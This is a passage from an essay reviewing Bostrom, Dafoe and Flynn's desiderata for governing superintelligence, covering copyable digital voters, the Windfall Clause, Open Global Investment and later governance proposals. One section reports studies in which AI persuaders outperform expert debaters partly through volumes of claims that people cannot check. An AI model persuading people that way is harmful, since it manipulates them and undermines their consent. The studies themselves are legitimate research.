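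The problem remains even if the new minds work. Shulman and Bostrom explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that firms could keep producing digital workers until wages fell to what it costs to run one, which might be too little for humans to live on.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that societies must either make people meet certain conditions before creating new minds or risk a world in which vast numbers of minds get just enough to keep them working and are deleted when they stop being cost-effective. They prefer population controls. For example, a would-be creator might have to set aside enough money to guarantee the new mind an adequate life. At a 2% return, a mind that cost $1,000 a year to run and might live forever would need an endowment of $50,000. In a growing economy, the state could also allow some minds without an endowment, as long as the population grew no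 faster than the economy.

An endowment rule would make reproduction depend on wealth, and someone would have to decide what counts as an "adequate" endowment for a mind whose needs nobody understands well. If digital workers are productive, the rule would also have to apply nearly everywhere to prevent a regulatory race to the bottom, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say that avoiding subsistence wages in that case would take global coordination.

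### One million humans and one digital voter

Copying also threatens democracy. Suppose a country of one million human voters gives a vote to one digital mind, which then makes a million copies of itself that share its political views. The country now has 1,000,001 digital voters and 1,000,000 human ones, so the digital minds win even if every human votes the other way. If the copies can also copy themselves, the digital minds reach a majority after 20 rounds of doubling.

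Bostrom and colleagues call the result a trilemma. A democracy can deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds equivalent to humans in function and experience. It can limit the creation of new persons who would qualify for a vote. Or it can let people buy political power by paying for copies. At $100 per copy, the million copies needed for a majority in our imaginary country would cost $100 million. A rival could cancel out their votes by paying for a million copies of a mind with the opposite views. The two sides would have spent $200 million without either gaining an advantage over the other, and anyone who couldn't afford copies would lose influence.

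Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn discuss two voting rules that might help. Under inherited votes, a voter who creates a new person must share an existing vote with that person, so the voting power of each "clan" stays constant. Hanson's speed-weighted voting gives more votes to digital minds that run on faster computers. The table applies both rules to the example, assuming that votes are proportional to speed and that a mind running at human speed gets one vote.

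| Rule | Human votes | Digital votes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| No votes for digital minds | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| No copying | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Inherited votes | 1,000,000 | 1, shared by 1,000,001 minds |
| Speed-weighted, copies at human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| Speed-weighted, copies at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,001 |

Inherited votes remove the incentive to copy oneself for political gain. But each copy ends up with about a millionth of a vote, even if it is as much a person as any human in the country, so the rule still denies some persons equal votes. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would apply it to biological children too. If two parents shared their votes equally with their children, each family member would have two-thirds of a vote in a family with one child and a third in a family with four. Adopting the rule after the mind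 had copied itself would make the copies' majority permanent.

Weighting votes by a mind's speed stops only the cheapest way to gain votes, which is to run many slow copies. A mind with enough money for a million copies at human speed still wins, and it could get the same result without copies by running a million times faster. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the rule favours minds that can afford fast hardware or have jobs that require it. In effect, the rule allocates votes by computing power, so it makes buying an election more expensive but does not prevent it.

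### Fair treatment of minds unlike ours

Shulman and Bostrom offer a test, missing from the earlier work, for whether it is unjust to impose such rules on digital minds. They start from the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Then they ask what rules we would accept for ourselves if we had the same powers as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring a deposit or issuing a quota of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. By this test, similar limits on digital minds would not be discriminatory.

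The test works well for limits on creators but less well for inherited votes, which penalize the copy for what its creator did. Most of us would hesitate to give a child a fraction of a vote because the parents had broken a law on cloning. This suggests regulating copying where possible and reducing votes only as a fallback. By 2023 Bostrom and Shulman had narrowed the trilemma to those two remedies. They held that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

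Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human can. A digital mind might need far less income than a human, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. If a universal basic income went wherever it did the most good, money that could buy a human one day of life might go to a digital mind that could live on it for a year.

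*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual but then include large numbers of minds among the ways to create one. The distinction matters for policy because limits on copying would prevent large numbers of ordinary minds, none with a special claim of its own, from outvoting humanity, but would not address a single mind whose needs outweighed everyone else's.

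For that case, Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise much like epsilon-magnanimity, with 99.99% of resources going to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare gets 99.99% of the best possible outcome. Humans might get more than 90% of what they could want, because 0.01% of such an economy would be an astronomical amount. The difficulty is making the stronger party keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to keep it, but acknowledge that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable.

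### Three demands on those who decide

The nine desiderata discussed so far describe outcomes. Bostrom and colleagues add three about the process that leads to those outcomes, each based on a special circumstance.

The desideratum of "first-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding" comes from the novelty of the situation. Habits and institutions rest on assumptions that might suddenly be false, such as that voters can't be copied. Decision-makers would have to rethink such matters from scratch and might face philosophical or religious questions that governments usually avoid. They would need wisdom, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn define as the ability to "reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". They would also need to understand the technology well enough to choose the right experts and follow their arguments, because a leader who sees AI as a black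 box can only pick between conflicting verdicts.

The case for "speed and decisiveness" rests on the pace of events, which is also the concern behind non-turbulence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want it to be possible to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements at short notice. This is in tension with wisdom, which they say includes the humility to change one's mind about fundamental things. A quick decision is safer if people can undo it, and Bostrom and Shulman later advised against making many permanent choices early, especially any that might remove the will to reverse them.

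"Adaptability" comes from the prospect that AI will undermine existing rules and norms. For example, a life sentence may be just when it means a few decades, but not when medicine can extend life for centuries. The right to have as many children as one likes is hard to defend for beings who can copy themselves. AI researchers may have to give up some of the openness that scientists usually prize.

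### Consent and the super-persuader

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's main example of an undermined norm is consent, which makes many otherwise wrongful acts acceptable. Taking someone's money, for instance, is theft unless that person agrees to it. Someone with a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost any belief or deal, could obtain consent to practically anything, so consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction.

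AI can already persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research.

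These systems are still a long way from being super-persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading does little to protect consent, because a signature still binds after the persuasion has worn off. Similarly, in their last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, though about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again.

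Agreeing to a deal is also an act, and an AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

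When the researchers in the debating experiments limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make, and participants were largely unable to tell which were false. Bostrom and Shulman had proposed special interfaces to limit people's exposure to highly persuasive AI. A cap on message length and speed would be a simple version, and a cooling-off period before a contract became binding would let some of the persuasive effect fade. Neither would help much against an AI that could persuade people in a few sentences.

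### Is there still a reason to vote?

Bostrom and colleagues also reconsider political participation, which people usually defend on three grounds. Voters contribute information, they make sure that their interests count, and taking part may be good in itself. A superintelligent AI might weaken the first argument by gathering all the relevant evidence without asking anyone, and the second by learning what people want from their behaviour and even predicting how their preferences will change. The intrinsic value of participation might survive, or people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to take part when doing so only made decisions worse.

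The argument about interests looks weaker if the AI is also a super-persuader, because an AI that can change what people want could make its predictions come true. Elections are an imperfect check on whether rulers have understood their citizens, and a system that replaced elections would need some other check that it couldn't influence.

Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, reject the idea that better decisions could justify handing over authority. They see democracy as a form of self-determination, in which people who must obey the rules take part as equals in making them. On their view, a parliament may delegate tasks to an AI or rely on its advice, but an AI can't be the ultimate source of political authority, however good its decisions are. This argument depends mostly on the value of participation itself, which Bostrom and colleagues treat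 as the least certain consideration, so it will not persuade readers who value voting only for its results.

### Where legitimacy fits

The three process desiderata don't include legitimacy, consent, participation or accountability. An autocrat with excellent scientific advisers, sound judgement and the power to rewrite the constitution overnight could satisfy all three. Bostrom and colleagues discuss legitimacy and the other missing norms, but as things that AI might undermine and that societies would need to re-examine.

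Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that people who judge AI governance by its outcomes risk overlooking whether its procedures are legitimate. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they add that a focus on outcomes reduces governance to carrying out an agenda that somebody has already set. They illustrate legitimacy by comparing the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal AI principles. The two sets of ideals are hard to tell apart, but only the EU's rules trace back to its citizens through a chain of elections and appointments.

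Their 2023 commentary cites a separate research agenda by Dafoe, not the vector field paper, but its criticism also applies to much of the paper's list of twelve desiderata. Nine desiderata describe outcomes, and the other three describe qualities that help any ruler decide well. When Bostrom and colleagues list the grounds for political participation, they mention legitimacy only in a footnote, where the aim is to make decisions seem legitimate. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, distinguish people's belief that decisions are legitimate from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether a ruler has the right to rule.

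Bostrom and colleagues can reply that adaptability is compatible with keeping old norms, since they say that some may need "greater than usual vigilance". Accountability could be one of these. The desideratum about speed doesn't require emergency powers either, because its wording also allows for a capacity to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. A parliament that paused development to hold a public debate would satisfy it.

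This shows that the list is compatible with democracy, but not that it favours it. A government that strengthened consent and one that abolished it could both claim to have adapted "as appropriate", and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn don't say who should judge. Their method seems to support a further desideratum. If AI makes it easier to usurp power and concentrate it in a few hands, anyone who values accountability has reason to protect it more than usual, and most people would welcome that as general advice. Slowing development doesn't avoid the question either, because somebody would need the authority to impose the slower pace on every developer in the world.

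## What later work took from the paper

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left others to turn their desiderata into concrete proposals. Several such proposals now exist, but a proposal can resemble the paper without drawing on it, even when one of the three wrote the proposal. Citations are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, although some authors cite a work only to point readers towards it.

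### Who cites it, and for what

The University of Oxford's *AI* is a case study for the UK's 2021 research assessment, which graded universities partly on their effects outside academia. It lists the chapter as one of six works behind the Future of Humanity Institute's influence. Its summary of the research refers to the other five works by letter but never to the chapter, and its account of the influence refers by letter to only one, a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Oxford credits testimony by the institute's researchers with informing recommendations from committees in both houses of Parliament, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with helping to attract philanthropic money to AI safety. Timing may partly explain the chapter's absence from both sections, since the committees heard that testimony in 2016 and 2017 and the chapter came out two months before the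 assessment period ended.

*Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, makes 15 recommendations to the European Union. Its first footnote lists the early working paper among "useful entry points into the literature". Some of the recommendations resemble the desiderata. Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines, because people could copy a suffering mind on a vast scale. He also wants institutions that can respond much faster to new technology. But he supports the ban with his own earlier work, so the footnote isn't evidence that he took either idea from Bostrom and colleagues.

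Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), makes more use of the paper, which he co-wrote. It cites the paper for the benefits that advanced AI could bring and for the argument that people may agree to share future wealth while they don't yet know who will own it. In a section on values, Dafoe lists the desiderata but leaves out mind crime prevention and population policy, the two that concern digital minds. He also describes the main conflict among the desiderata, which the original list does not include. He thinks the broad principle of security, which covers AI safety and conditional stabilization, is in tension with that of autonomy, which covers freedom, continuity and sovereignty.

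### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which Dafoe and Flynn also helped write, is the most detailed proposal with a documented link to the paper. It suggests that AI firms sign a binding pledge now to give away part of any extreme profits they earn later. The amount depends on a firm's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates below are only an illustration.

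| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands. A firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would pay nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9%, and a fifth of the last 1%. It would pay 0.209% of gross world product in total, or about a tenth of its profits. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band. The low rate in that band gives firms practice at paying and makes it harder for them to claim later that they never meant the pledge seriously. Since a firm always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, it has no reason to hold its profits down.

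In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter conference paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated what signing would cost a firm. They imagined a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They reached this figure by taking 10% off for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, gives about $1.1 billion. Either figure is small for a large technology firm, because the firm will probably never have to pay.

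The clause would share gains with people in every country, as universal benefit requires, and firms would commit to it before anyone knew which of them would win. But it would not follow the Risk Compensation Principle, under which those who put others at risk should pay in proportion to the probable harm. Because payments depend only on profits, a reckless firm that lost the race would owe nothing, while a careful firm that won might owe hundreds of billions.

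O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes might be better overall, since elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. But they argue that it is easier to persuade a few firms than to reform the tax system, and that most taxes stay in the country that collects them. They also worry that firms will find loopholes or break the pledge. Good drafting would help with the loopholes, but they doubt the clause alone can deal with a firm that deliberately ignores it.

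Judging by their citations, O'Keefe and colleagues drew on the vector field paper more narrowly than the overlap with universal benefit suggests. They quote its passage on turbulence at length to argue that payments would cushion people who lose their jobs and make unrest less likely. They also cite it on economic growth, unemployment and the advantages of being first. The conference paper's conclusion includes the reasoning behind universal benefit, that "humanity at large will have borne the risk", but gives no citation for it.

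Oxford traces the idea to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, which used the name "windfall clause" for a rule under which shareholders would keep profits up to perhaps a trillion dollars a year and humanity would share the rest.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's later proposal, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), relies less on generosity. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and let people, funds and governments around the world buy shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety and promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force out foreign owners. To back up the promise, other countries could hold digital keys needed to keep the data centres running. If the host seized a company, enough of these countries acting together could shut the centres down.

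Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any institution invented for AGI, and that rivals who own part of a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. In June 2025 he thought the world already roughly fitted the model, so supporting the model would largely mean resisting nationalization.

He doesn't cite the 2020 chapter, though he cites Dafoe's research agenda and uses the chapter's term "resource-satiable". The proposal is therefore more a test of the desiderata than an application of them. The ratings in the table are a judgement based on his description.

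| Desideratum | How well the model serves it |
|---|---|
| Expeditious progress | Well: private investors pay, and work need not wait for a treaty |
| AI safety | Partly: safety depends on government rules, though a single company with a big lead could afford to pause |
| Conditional stabilization | Partly: the host can halt its own companies but not foreign rivals |
| Non-turbulence | Well: it keeps familiar laws and institutions |
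| Universal benefit | Poorly: people without savings depend on taxes, charities or funds that invest for them |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | Fairly well: one generous large owner might be enough |
| Continuity | Very well: it protects existing property |
| Mind crime prevention | Hardly at all: Bostrom only remarks that a private company could more easily justify spending on the welfare of its models |
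| Population policy | Not at all: he leaves a world shared with digital minds for later |
| First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Unclear: much depends on who runs the companies |
| Speed and decisiveness | Well: executives can act faster than legislators |
| Adaptability | Poorly: the host gives up options that it might later need |

The low rating for universal benefit is fair even though the girl in Azerbaijan could gain if her country's oil fund bought shares. The fund would pay the market price for them, like any other investor, so the purchase would not compensate her for a risk she never accepted.

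Bostrom's answer is closer to epsilon-magnanimity. He says that if one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. That is about right, since 0.1% of 1,000 galaxies is one galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars for some eight billion people. He grants that such abundance may never arrive and that many people also care about their position relative to others.

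In his argument about fairness, he compares the model with a US government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. In a nationalized project, Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, would own everything. Even if they all had equal stakes, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

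That comparison is correct, but it depends on which countries share the public project and how concentration is measured. By the same formula, a public project that the United States shared equally with the European Union would cover nearly 10% of humanity and score about 0.90, as good as open investment. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom thinks stocks are even more concentrated. In his nationalized project, no 1% of humanity could hold more than 1 ÷ 4.2, or 24%. Anyone who worries mainly about extreme concentration could therefore prefer nationalization, provided the government gave citizens equal stakes. Bostrom doubts that it would, and he points out that taxes on a private company's profits would spread the gains further.

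Some critics also doubt that investors can trust the promises, since China restricts foreign ownership and a future US government might break its word. Bostrom replied that this affects whether the model will come about, not whether it is desirable, and that foreigners still buy plenty of American bonds. This reply dismisses the objection too quickly, because the case for the model rests largely on its being realistic. Others object that the model does nothing about rogue AI or misuse and does not build towards a pause. Bostrom said that governments could add further measures, but accepted that people who want a pause need a different proposal.

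Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected that the model rewards the founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that nobody currently taxes people for raising existential risk, that punishing them afterwards for following existing incentives might be a mistake, and that blame is a better tool. He would accept higher taxes, but not rates near 100%. The Risk Compensation Principle supports Dai's objection, because payment in advance avoids the unfairness of changing the rules later.

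Wide ownership also need not bring wide control. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but he also suggests special share classes to reassure founders who fear losing control. In his example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000. If there were one founders' share for every 999 ordinary shares, the founders would hold a majority of the votes with a thousandth of the stock. Bostrom and colleagues define concentration to include influence as well as income, and selling shares on these terms would reduce only the concentration of income. This arrangement might still be safer if the founders put caution ahead of profit, but the safety would then come from the founders rather than from wide ownership.

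### Ranked goals and minimum conditions

Two works from 2026 do what Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn avoided, and say how much each goal matters.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gives five desiderata in rough order of importance. The project should be politically feasible. It should have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. No single country should control superintelligence, countries outside the project should benefit from it, and the project should avoid locking in major decisions. MacAskill's main text does not mention the vector field paper. Both papers use the word "desiderata", but this is weak evidence of a link.

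The ranking affects the details of the plan. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes because it would probably refuse to join otherwise, and he admits that limiting the founding members to a small group is unjust to most of the world. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

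Countries that stop training the most advanced models would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, Azerbaijan would get about 0.03% of the equity. It would pay nothing for this stake and have a firmer claim than under open investment. MacAskill proposes the arrangement mainly to discourage outsiders from stealing or racing, and he counts fairness as a further benefit.

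He could not have decided from an unranked list whether to put feasibility before fair representation. Ranking them narrows the plan's audience, because someone who puts representation first has reason to reject the plan from the start.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses minimum conditions instead. He asks whether people could properly give a superintelligent AI limited authority, for example to monitor existential risks, if they kept the right to override it and had to renew its mandate regularly. He sets six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (people can correct the system or shut it down), non-domination (nobody holds unchecked power over others), limits on scope, and resilience when something fails. An arrangement that fails any one of them is inadequate.

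He finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but he thinks those with legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. Even with full access to the AI's reasoning, citizens might be unable to follow it well enough to judge whether its reasons were acceptable. They would also have no effective way to contest its decisions, however kind it was.

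Rost adds that safeguards which normally back each other up could fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors and replace them. But each of these checks requires overseers who can tell good work from bad, and they might lose that ability with a superintelligent system.

Rost calls the vector field paper the closest precedent for his inquiry, but correctly notes that it neither specifies necessary conditions nor classifies failures. His six conditions can rule out a proposal, unlike the paper's list of twelve things to care more about, and they include legitimacy and accountability, which the list omits. But they depend on particular political theories. Someone who judges governments only by results would not accept that a benevolent ruler fails merely because nobody can contest its power. Rejecting a proposal for failing a single condition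 is also very strict. Rost admits that existing institutions do not fully meet all six, so his test is more useful for showing where superintelligence would make things worse than for deciding what to permit.

### The list and the method

Of these authors, only Rost discusses the vector field as a method. He describes it correctly and says he is extending it, but in practice he replaces it, because he takes his standards from existing theories of government and does not ask how someone with different values should adjust.

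The other citations concern the paper's contents. O'Keefe and colleagues use its economics and its account of turbulence, and Metzinger recommends reading the draft. None of them reuses the method, which would mean taking a new circumstance and working out how it should shift several different outlooks. Dafoe comes closest when he introduces the desiderata as goals that "gain distinctive importance" in a world with superintelligence. He keeps the comparison with ordinary times but does not test it against different starting views.
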